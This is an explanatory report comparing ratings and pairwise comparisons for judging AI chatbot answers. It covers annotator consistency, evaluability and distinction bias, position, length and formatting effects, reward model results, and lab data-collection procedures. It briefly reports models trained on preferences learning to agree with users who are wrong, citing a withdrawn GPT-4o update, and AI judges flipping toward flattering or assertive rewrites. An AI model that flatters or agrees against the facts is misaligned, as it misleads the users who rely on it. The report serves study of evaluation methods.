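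Experts used the rating scale very differently. One expert's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of ratings at the extremes, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81%. An average of such ratings reflects the raters' habits as well as the painting's quality. But a generous expert can still rank paintings in the same order as a strict one, so generosity alone can't explain the gap in Kendall's W. Some of the gap may come from ties, since rating 50 paintings on a five-point scale leaves many with the same score. The researchers acknowledge that the experts also knew the paintings better by the time they compared them.

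A bigger reservation is that the comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time, while the ratings took about 7. When the researchers converted the ratings into the same 612 pairs, the comparisons still produced more agreement. This check equalises the number of pairs but not the time spent on them.

The money might have been better spent on more raters. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how the reliability of an average grows with the number of judges. Given the correlations above, nine experts who rate would produce an average ranking about as reliable as five who compare. Nine raters per category would need about 13 hours in total. Fewer comparisons could also have been enough, because in tests with an AI model's judgements, the ranking seemed to settle well before 612 pairs. But to match the raters' total of 13 hours, each expert could make only about 70 comparisons among 50 paintings.

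Ratings were necessary in any case to fix the scale. Experts compared paintings only within a category, so their choices can't show whether a good landscape is as good as a good figure painting. The anchors described earlier solved this. The researchers chose up to six for each category and quality, with ratings close to 2, 3 or 4, and converted each comparison score q with

rating = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aq + b))

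They set a and b so that the anchors landed near the ratings experts had given them.

These were paintings, and an expert can take in two paintings at a glance and go back and forth between them, which is harder with two long answers from a model. A painting also can't contain a false claim that the viewer has to check.

### Both formats on model responses

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested comparisons on answers that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. The prompts were designed to produce three levels of quality. Practising lawyers compared the answers in pairs and also scored answers against a rubric, a checklist of criteria with points for each.

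The lawyers preferred the answer intended to be better in 67% of comparisons. Rubric scores put the two answers in the intended order only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The gap widened when about 50 judgements of each kind were pooled for each task. The average correlation with the intended order was then 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. Comparisons also took less than half as long as rubric scoring.

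This is a striking result for expert work, but scoring with a rubric differs from giving a 1–5 rating. A lawyer who gives an overall rating can consider anything, while a rubric limits the score to criteria written in advance. The "correct" order also came from the prompts. If the prompts mainly changed style and depth, and the rubrics mainly rewarded specific facts, the rubrics could have measured something real that the study counted as failure.

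Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons of the same model responses, so their study most closely matches the choice developers face. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses, rated each on a five-step scale for helpfulness and other qualities, and then chose one of six preference options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed too much, leaving 7,118 comparisons.

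The two formats mostly agreed. The correlation between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90. But when two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons captured differences that were too small for the rating scale. The agreement is partly due to the design, since annotators saw both responses when rating them. People who see only one response might rate it differently.

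The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better response higher.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
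| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The researchers weighted each comparison by multiplying its loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If the chosen response already leads by 2 points, for example, a "much better" label raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.38, so the model adjusts more to that pair. They also tried requiring a larger score gap for stronger preferences, but this scored 91.5, the same as using only which response was preferred.

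The researchers conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. The results fit that conclusion but can't rule out small differences. With 2,985 items, chance can move a score by about half a point, which is more than the gap between ratings and weighted comparisons. The advantage of combining them is also small. Earlier in the project, the researchers found that comparisons computed from ratings trained worse reward models than comparisons collected directly.

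RewardBench tests only whether a model puts two responses in the right order, so it can't measure the main advantage of ratings, which is that they give scores a fixed meaning. A model trained on helpfulness ratings typically gives scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. The best model trained with comparisons gave the test responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which have no fixed meaning.

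## Why a choice between two answers can differ from a judgement of one

The annotators who rated responses for *HelpSteer2-Preference* saw both responses together, but most chatbot users see only one. Psychologists have studied this difference since the early 1990s, mainly with consumer goods. They found that people who see two options together may prefer one, while people who see only one option at a time value the other more highly.

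Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, describes two modes of judgement: joint evaluation, in which the same person sees the options side by side, and separate evaluation, in which different people each see one option. The mode doesn't depend on the form of the question, since people can rate two answers side by side or rate one alone. Hsee asked for a price in both modes, so the form of the question couldn't explain any difference between the modes.

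In Hsee's best-known experiment, 116 students imagined that they were music majors with $10 to $50 to spend on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Students who saw only one offered more for the intact dictionary, about $24 compared with $20 for the larger one. A gap that large between the separate groups would arise by chance about one time in ten, but the reversal between seeing both dictionaries and seeing only one was far too large to be chance.

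Hsee's evaluability hypothesis is that an attribute people find hard to judge in isolation has more influence when they can compare two options. For example, few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When students see both dictionaries side by side, they can easily tell that one has twice as many entries.

If that is right, knowing the usual range of an attribute should remove the reversal even for people who see only one option. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound, but some also learned that most players range from 0.002% to 0.012%. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives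 the average prices.

| What students knew about distortion | What they saw | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less is better | Both players | $228 | $204 |
| Less is better | One player | $212 | $256 |
| The usual range as well | Both players | $222 | $186 |
| The usual range as well | One player | $222 | $177 |

Students who knew the range ranked the players the same way whether they saw one or both. This suggests that a reviewer who already knows the correct answer can notice a mistake in a model's response without seeing a second one.

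Ratings can also be insensitive to differences when raters don't know the range of possible values. In another experiment, Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 from an unfamiliar test score. Students who knew only that higher was better gave an applicant with 1,100 points an average of 5.1 and one with 1,400 points 5.8. When students knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. Someone rating a single chatbot answer is in a similar position to the first group if they don't know how good such answers can be.

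### When comparison exaggerates

Comparison can also make a difference look more important than it will feel later. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems and to rate their happiness from 1 to 9. Students who compared several outcomes thought selling 240 copies would make them 5.2 points happier than selling 80. Among students who each considered one outcome, the difference was only 0.7 points. But those students rated selling 80 copies 5.0 points higher than selling none, a difference that the students who compared outcomes underestimated.

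Hsee and Zhang argue that people who see only one outcome can tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good. Comparison therefore exaggerates differences of degree more than differences between good and bad. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced sales with grades, which students know how to judge without a comparison.

This bias may lead people to choose the option they will enjoy less. In another experiment, Hsee and Zhang offered students a choice between recalling a failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate and recalling a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate, whether they were choosing for themselves or for other students. The researchers assigned a separate group of students one combination each, without mentioning the alternative. On a scale from −4 to 4, those who recalled a failure rated their experience −0.7 on average,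 and those who recalled a success rated it 2.4.

Replication results are mixed. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the experiments with 824 people. They replicated the result about poems, but the other experiment, in which people predicted how they would feel after tasks with positive or negative words, did not consistently show the effect. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt. The chocolate experiment was not one of the two, so the evidence that comparison leads to worse choices is weaker than the evidence that it exaggerates imagined differences.

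### Two constructed cases

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which Celsius setting to use for a recipe that calls for 350°F. Answer A gives 200°C and answer B gives 175°C. A reader who sees only A and doesn't know the conversion will probably find it clear and helpful. A reader who sees both answers can tell that at least one is wrong and can check the conversion, which gives about 177°C. A reader who doesn't check may still pick A, because the disagreement alone doesn't show which answer is wrong.

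Suppose a user asks how to mute the microphone in a video call. One answer names the button in a single sentence, and the other takes three sentences to name the same button. Either answer solves the problem in seconds, and someone who sees only one will hardly notice its length. Someone who sees both and has to choose will probably choose by length, because it is almost the only difference between them.

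Suppose 80% of readers choose a recipe with the correct baking temperature over one with the wrong temperature, and 80% choose the shorter of two answers about a microphone. The Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs the same score difference, 1.39, although the wrong temperature ruins a cake and the longer answer's extra sentences take a few seconds to read. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) acknowledges this limitation in its own method of comparing systems, which estimates how likely people are to prefer one system but not by how much. A new system that most people prefer may therefore be too small an improvement to be worth deploying. Asking readers how strongly they prefer an answer may not solve the problem, because they would still be judging the two answers side by side.

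### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, measured how much separate ratings and direct comparisons of chatbot answers disagree. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small, long outdated model. Four people rated each of 1,000 answers from 1 to 7, and four people compared each of 500 pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers then converted the ratings into preferences.

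| Result for the 500 pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same result | 41% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14% |

In the study, choosing between two answers and judging each one separately gave different results for about 60% of pairs, but in most of those cases one format produced a tie. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that did both tasks on a larger set, was similarly inconsistent, with the same result in 42% of pairs and opposite winners in 9%.

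Some of the disagreement would probably have occurred even if the format had stayed the same. Bansal and colleagues also checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority view of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 63% agreement. Agreement between the ratings and the comparisons, scored by the same rule, is also 63%. The check is rough because one person's choice is noisier than a pooled result, but it means the 60% figure can't be attributed to the change of format alone.

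The researchers' explanations don't settle what caused the disagreement either. According to their summary, people rate denser answers higher but favour accuracy when they compare answers. In an example they discuss at length, however, annotators preferred the denser answer in the comparison and marked it down when they rated it alone.

The study also changed two things at once, since annotators who rated an answer gave a score instead of a choice and did not have the other answer beside it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators saw both answers throughout and the two formats agreed closely, which suggests that seeing the other answer matters more than the form of the question. But the two studies used different models and annotators, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* left out the most disputed pairs.

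The format also affected which system appeared better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each reward model to select the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, and people judged the selected answers against those of an OpenAI model on 553 new prompts. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

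| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

The reward model trained on comparisons had a clear lead when evaluated by comparison. Under ratings, the model trained on ratings led by 0.7 points, but with 553 prompts a win rate typically varies by about 2 points through chance alone, so that lead is too small to distinguish from chance. A developer could still reach a different decision depending on the format.

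In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, one of several later studies of AI judges, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers a model preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewriting reversed about 35% of preferences when the model compared the answers, but only 9% when it scored them separately. In a test with answers that followed their instructions equally well, the models gave identical scores 85–93% of the time but called a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons. The stability of separate scoring may partly reflect insensitivity, since a judge that gave every answer a 6 would never change its preference.

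*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) also found that AI judges favour wordy answers and an authoritative tone more strongly when they compare two answers than when they score one. *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, a 2026 study of AI judges of speech, found that adding a second of silence to each end of a clip barely changed one judge's scores. In comparisons, though, the same judge preferred the padded clip only about 7% of the time. Other judges gave mixed results or many ties. Both studies tested AI judges, so they don't show how strongly people react to the same features.

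### From a choice to a better service

Developers who release a model because people preferred its answers usually reason that if people choose answer A over answer B when they see both, users who see only A will be better served than users who see only B. They are assuming that A won because of something users need, that this advantage still matters when B is absent, and that it outweighs any drawbacks.

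The choice doesn't show why A won. In the oven example, the winning answer is probably more accurate, and in the microphone example it is only shorter. A developer has to look at the answers, or ask for reasons, to tell these cases apart.

Whether answer A still has an advantage when the user doesn't see B depends on what "better served" means. A user who gets the correct oven temperature benefits even without knowing that another answer was wrong, but may be no more satisfied than someone who got the wrong temperature, at least until they bake. A comparison can therefore predict benefits from accuracy that a rating of one answer would miss. It may also predict a benefit from small differences in style that users never notice.

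Exaggerating a small advantage does little harm if the chosen answer is no worse in other ways. Users lose nothing if raters prefer the shorter microphone answer. The choice is misleading when a difference that looks large in comparison outweighs one that matters more in use, as the larger chocolate outweighed the unpleasant memory. For example, a reader might choose the more thorough of two sets of instructions, although users who saw only one set would follow the simpler one more easily. Training could make this worse if it rewards the same small preference thousands of times and the model takes it too far.

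### Which judgement to trust

Hsee and colleagues recommend joint evaluation when the aim is to find the objectively best option. In one experiment in Hsee (1998), people who saw one serving of ice cream offered more for 7 ounces in an overfilled cup than for 8 ounces in an underfilled one. People who saw both offered more for the larger serving. Similarly, a list of a medicine's side effects may look complete until the reader sees a fuller list beside it. Joint evaluation is therefore better for judging accuracy and completeness, provided that the person can check the differences it reveals.

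Separate evaluation is the better guide to how an answer will seem to someone who sees only that answer, including whether it is clear, pleasant to read and a reasonable length. Developers can collect such judgements by showing each person one answer, as an A/B test does with users of a product. But a side-by-side judgement is closer to actual use when readers will compare the answer with others, as when an employer reads a chatbot's cover letter next to those of other applicants.

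The two modes can also be combined. Hsee and Zhang suggest that someone buying home loudspeakers should listen to each pair in a different room and write down an overall impression of one before hearing the other. Jeong and colleagues had AI judges assess each answer independently before comparing them, which reduced the bias and improved results on a test with deliberately misleading answers. Human annotators could likewise rate one answer before seeing the second. The second rating would not be fully independent, though, because annotators may remember the first answer and compare.

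## How consistent people's choices are and what biases them

People who compare the same two answers don't always choose the same one. A person may contradict their own earlier choice, or two people may disagree because they want different things from an answer. Developers often call all such variation noise, although the causes differ. Most people may also make the same mistake, such as choosing a confident answer that is wrong.

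Collecting more judgements reduces the error from inconsistency but not from a bias that readers share. Suppose each reader has a 60% chance of choosing the correct one of two answers, and readers make their mistakes independently. A majority of 11 readers then picks the correct answer 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so 98% of the time. But if the wrong answer is persuasive enough to lower each reader's chance to 40%, adding readers makes the developer more confident in the wrong result, because a majority of 11 is right 25% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time.

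Collecting more judgements doesn't resolve differences in taste. If 60% of people prefer long answers and 40% prefer short ones, a thousand judgements will measure that split accurately, but no single answer will suit everyone.

### How often people agree with themselves

The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, only one answer drew on personal information about the participant. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

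| First judgement | Same answer preferred three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The other 24 comparisons were not necessarily reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time.

In a simple model, a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, so they make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 68% when p is 80%, which means about one choice in five would differ from the person's usual one. Taking the majority of three independent choices would reduce that to about one in ten. For pairs in which participants first called one output "slightly better", p is only 71%.

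With 75 comparisons, the overall share could easily be 11 points higher or lower, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The gap is still in the direction Thurstone would have predicted for answers close in quality.

The researchers dropped the slight preferences when they trained and tested their reward model, which left 291 of the 673 non-tied judgements. This makes the data more consistent but removes the close cases, which may be most of the evidence a developer has when choosing between two similar versions of a model.

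### How often people agree with each other

Inconsistency limits how much people can agree. If two people have the same preferences but each independently departs from their usual choice a fifth of the time, they will agree on only 68% of pairs. Agreement of about 70% between annotators therefore doesn't show that they have different preferences.

Several studies report similar figures. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked three PhD students to compare 300 pairs of answers in Chinese. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) used up to ten annotators to compare models that are long outdated. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compares research ideas produced by AI systems. All three studies allowed ties. Yang and colleagues did not allow ties, and they compared each lawyer's choice with the majority choice of the other lawyers.

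| Study | Who is compared | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Two students | 77–80% |
| Boubdir and colleagues | Two annotators | About 70% |
| Yang and colleagues | One lawyer and the majority of the others | 66% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Two annotators | 44% |

The lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers, so their figure measures agreement about levels of quality rather than particular texts. Jin and colleagues put the usual range of agreement in earlier work at 60–75%.

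Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two people give the same answer, and some of it is luck. Two people who toss coins agree half the time. If they choose at random among A, B and a tie, they agree a third of the time. Chance-corrected measures remove this luck. The best known for two people is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

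Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Raw agreement of 70% gives a kappa of 0.40 if annotators use two options equally often, but 0.55 if they use three equally often. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and works with any number of annotators.

Ties explain much of the low 44% agreement. The two annotators chose opposite sides only 10% of the time, and in the other 46% of cases just one of them called a tie. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern among five people who judged 120 pairs of answers. Their alpha was 0.47, but 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a choice. When two annotators both picked a side, their average kappa was 0.68, equivalent to 84% raw agreement if each side wins half the time. These people mostly agreed about which answer was better,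 but not about when the difference was large enough to count. The researchers had left out a sixth annotator for agreeing too little with the others, which raises these agreement figures.

High agreement doesn't prove that judgements are accurate, because people who share an error also agree. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), for example, three AI judges agreed with one another about 80% of the time and with people about 70% of the time, yet all three favoured the response shown second. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it more than 60% of the time.

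### When people want different things

Some disagreement persists however carefully people judge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined both what people wrote about AI responses and how they rated them. It found that 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response, and 7% for a shorter one. People who had asked for shorter responses in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. Random error would not carry over between conversations like this, so these people probably differed in taste.

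Keeping only the majority choice hides how much annotators disagreed, since a vote of six to four is recorded the same way as a vote of ten to none. Boubdir and colleagues instead averaged the annotators' choices and counted a nearly even split as a tie. The average preserves the size of the disagreement but not which annotators preferred which output. When people disagree about how long a response should be, letting users set the length may work better than any average.

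### Position

A bias is a shared error that pushes choices in one direction. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public website for comparing chatbots, points out that many biases reflect ordinary human judgement rather than annotation mistakes. Using more careful annotators would therefore not necessarily remove them.

When two chatbot answers appear side by side, their position seems to have a negligible overall effect on which one people choose, even though readers might favour the second because it is fresher in their memory, or the first because they measure the other against it. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from the French site and found that the response labelled A won 49.94% of them. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, people also chose the second response almost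 exactly half the time.

The position people favor can depend on the interface. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 94 people judged answers as text or as audio, and in both formats they rated the second answer higher, by an estimated 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. Users of Copilot Arena, which suggests code as people type, chose the top suggestion 86% of the time.

The standard remedy for position bias is to randomize the order of the answers, as Boubdir and colleagues did. Some people may still choose by position, but their choices will then favour each model about equally often. This turns the bias into random noise, which more judgements can average out.

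An even overall split between the two positions can also hide individual annotators' habits that cancel out. Developers can look for these habits by showing some pairs twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how similar people find two responses, annotators saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. They also saw pairs of identical responses and gave them the highest similarity score in 31 of 32 cases. In a preference study without a tie option, identical pairs would measure position bias, since the responses give no reason to prefer one side.

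The effect of position is easier to isolate when the same person judges a pair of outputs in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that qualified people were often inconsistent when the order changed, but different annotators judged the two orders, so the contradictions could reflect position bias, individual inconsistency or differences in taste.

### Length

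People may choose a longer answer because it contains more useful information, or because they take its length as a sign of thoroughness without checking the content, and the recorded choice is the same either way.

In Yang and colleagues' study, the answers designed to be better also tended to be longer, so the researchers tried to estimate how much length had influenced the lawyers' choices. They regenerated the weaker answer in each pair to reverse which one was longer, and lawyers who had already taken part judged 300 of the new pairs. The researchers estimate that about 66% of the better answers' advantage over chance was associated with length. The lawyers had originally chosen the better answer 67% of the time, which is 17 points above chance. If the estimate applies to all the comparisons, about 11 of those points are associated with length, and the better answer would win only about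 45% of the time when it was shorter.

The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Length may also be part of quality in legal work, where a good answer often has to cover exceptions. Even so, the result weakens the earlier evidence that comparisons work better than rubrics, because the lawyers may have recovered the intended order, and done it quickly, partly by choosing the longer answer.

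People reward length more in some settings than in others. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, longer answers got higher ratings in both formats, but the effect was somewhat stronger for text, where people can see the length at a glance. In older data, *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that what people valued varied by task. For summaries, they cared most about whether the summary kept the original's intent and level of formality. AI models asked to write answers that would score well made them longer in every task.

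Applying the same length penalty to all tasks would overcorrect for length bias in some of them. Comparing answers of similar length is a more direct remedy, but it excludes cases where the extra length is useful.

### Formatting

Bold text and headings catch the eye before the reader has taken in a sentence, and they make an answer easier to skim. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated how strongly such features go with winning by adding them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

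log odds that A wins = a − b + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …

Here a and b are the two models' scores, each d is the difference between their answers in one feature, and each γ is that feature's weight. The table shows what happens when one answer exceeds the other in a feature by one standard deviation, roughly the typical difference.

| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | Win rate if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|
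| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |

Each effect is small, but a model that uses a lot of formatting benefits in every comparison. On the site's live ranking on 27 July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 was 47th by raw votes and 1st after adjusting for length and formatting. The same adjustment moved Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

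The adjusted ranking is not necessarily a better guide to ability. If better models also organise their answers more clearly, the adjustment removes some real differences in quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability that doesn't rely on such votes. The correlation with the index was 0.72 for raw votes, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for every measured feature. The researchers recommend publishing both the raw and adjusted rankings.

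Bold text was also less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single question, but only 3.1% higher odds after two or more. People who continue a conversation may read more closely, but users choose whether to continue, so those who do may also differ in other ways.

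Measuring how much formatting itself affects people's choices requires an experiment. The simplest is to have people compare the same text with and without bold and headings. A developer who cares only about content can strip the formatting from both answers before asking people to choose. That would be a mistake if users will see the formatting, because a well-placed heading can make an answer more useful.

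### A strong opening

Readers may form an impression from the first few lines and skim the rest, so the beginning of an answer can influence the choice more than it should. Lambert calls this prefix bias. *compar:IA* adds that some users may not read both responses carefully, and that faster responses may seem more reliable.

Lambert gives no figure for how much an answer's opening affects people's choices, and we can't measure this from ordinary votes because good answers often begin well. A developer could measure it by swapping the openings of two answers, where both still make sense, and checking whether people's preferences follow the openings or the rest of the text.

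Developers can also wait until both answers are complete before showing either, and hide the voting buttons until the reader reaches the end of both. Attention checks, which are questions anyone reading should get right, identify some people who skim. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, 12 of 106 participants failed one. But someone can pass such a check and still give too much weight to an answer's opening.

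### Agreement with the reader's own view

People may find an answer more accurate when it supports their opinions, because they check it against what they already believe. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, found evidence of this in early votes from Chatbot Arena. They used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo to rate the answers on 29 properties, such as politeness and clarity, and estimated how strongly each property affected people's choices. In the 388 conversations where the user's prompt revealed an opinion, support for that opinion was the property users favoured most.

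A model trained on such choices may learn to agree with people even when they are wrong. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model agreed with users too much.

One possible remedy, which Lambert presents as an open question, is to have someone other than the prompt's author judge the answers. This person has less reason to want a particular opinion confirmed but also knows less about what the author needed. Longer conversations become impractical, because the author would have to wait for the other person's choice before continuing. The remedy also can't be used when a product asks its users to compare answers to their own questions.

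### Errors the reader cannot see

Suppose a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give. One answer is 30 days, stated without qualification, which is wrong. The other is 60 days, which is correct, with a note to check for local exceptions. A reader who doesn't know the law may choose the first because it is clear and confident.

Li and colleagues estimated how much errors affected people's choices in the same early votes. The table gives the chance that an answer with fewer errors of a given kind wins if the two answers are otherwise equal. A figure of 50% means the errors make no difference.

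| Severity of errors | People | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% |

People barely penalised minor or moderate errors. They also disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits, so a cautious correct answer could lose both because it was cautious and because readers missed the other answer's mistake. The gap between people and GPT-4-Turbo may be somewhat exaggerated, because GPT-4-Turbo also identified the errors. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with about 85% of the errors it had found. The votes date from 2023. Today's models make fewer obvious mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

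Developers can reply that the problem is how they set the task, not comparison itself. But telling annotators to check facts doesn't give them the knowledge or time to do so. Some of Ziegler and colleagues' annotators, for example, seem to have looked for copied sentences instead. Experts can recognise more errors, although the lawyers' choices suggest that length still influences experts.

Fact-checking aids may help more, because they show readers something they would otherwise miss. In the example above, a link to the relevant law would let the tenant see that 30 days is wrong. It would work like the range of distortion figures that Hsee gave students judging CD players. But these aids take time to use, and a reader who already prefers one answer may not open the link.

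### Running the code

Code is hard to judge by reading, but people can often run it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where visitors compare programs by running them. A visitor asks for a program, two anonymous models each write one, and the site runs both. The visitor can click through the web pages, play the games or edit the code before choosing a winner, a tie or "both bad". The site shows the results only when both models have finished, so that visitors don't favour the faster one.

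In one example, the visitor asked for a website with a picture gallery. Both programs looked reasonable as text, but only one produced an attractive, working gallery when the site ran them. Running the JavaScript programs described earlier would also have let the annotators compare the output with the request.

The site collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations in which the visitor had sent at least two messages and the site had run the code. They tested whether 15 AI models could predict these votes, first from the code alone and then with the results of running it, such as screenshots. Thirteen of the models predicted more votes correctly with the results. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, improved from 58.7% to 66.2% overall and from 56.4% to 76.5% on requests for diagrams. One of the two that did worse, InternVL3-78B, fell from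 57.3% to 46.8%.

This shows that people's votes reflected things that are easier to see in the results of running the code than in the code itself, but not that running the code made their judgements more accurate. A direct test would randomly assign people to judge the same programs with or without running them, then compare each group's choices with the results of thorough tests.

Running a program may also lead people to give more weight to its appearance. A visitor can see that a login page looks good and accepts a password, but not that the program stores the password without encryption. Zhuo and colleagues let visitors rate correctness, efficiency and ease of maintenance separately, but these ratings were optional, and visitors would still have to read the code or run a security check to find the unencrypted password.

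## Comparisons by paid annotators and internal testers

Reading two long answers in full, checking their facts and running their code take time. Developers can reasonably ask people they pay to do this work. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models.

### How a collection round works

Developers often buy comparisons from companies that recruit and manage annotators. According to Lambert, these suppliers favour large or famous customers and discount the first batches to win new customers. He reports that some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal action, and that people who can judge mathematics or code are in such demand that developers have to book them weeks ahead.

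The developer first gathers prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers who tried OpenAI's models on a test page, where a recurring notice told them that their data could be used for training. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal details, and kept at most 200 prompts per customer, which stopped a few heavy users from dominating the dataset.

The developer then generates responses with one or more checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model in training, and writes instructions for the annotators. These cover priorities and awkward cases, such as whether a helpful answer should beat a refusal when a user asks for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected training data, but told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests.

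Annotators judge a trial batch, and the developer revises the instructions based on the results. Annotators then judge new batches every week. The developer uses these judgments to train a reward model, trains the main model against it, and uses the improved model to generate the next responses.

The $500,000 contract in Lambert's example lasts six weeks. The developer expects to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones, and hopes the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. If all six batches cost the same and the first two are unusable, the developer has spent about $167,000 on calibration. An inexperienced team may reach the last weeks without any improvement and still have to collect comparisons of responses from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons they didn't use in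 any final model.

Comparisons have to be collected on a tight schedule because each round of training changes the model's responses, so earlier comparisons no longer represent what it produces. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the chatbot of that name, warns that the reward model can then quickly become less accurate. For instance, a reward model might learn from early comparisons to prefer answers that follow the instructions. Once nearly all answers do, it has to rank them by differences it has rarely seen.

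Old comparisons are not necessarily harmful. Meta's researchers also trained their reward models on public comparisons of other models' responses and saw no sign that this made the reward models worse. Lambert acknowledges that the need for fresh data is not well documented, although several developers have reported gains from repeated rounds.

### Three laboratories' procedures

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each published a detailed account of their methods in 2022 or 2023. The models are now obsolete, but the accounts show why developers chose different formats. Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's InstructGPT, a successor to GPT-3. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes an early Anthropic chatbot.

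| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Mostly customers | Annotators | Annotators |
| Annotators' task | Rank 4–9 responses | Choose between two during a chat and give a strength | Choose between two and give a strength |
| Amount of data | 33,000 prompts | About 162,000 comparisons | About 1.4 million comparisons |
| Stated reason | Faster collection | Conversation is familiar and covers almost any task | More varied prompts |

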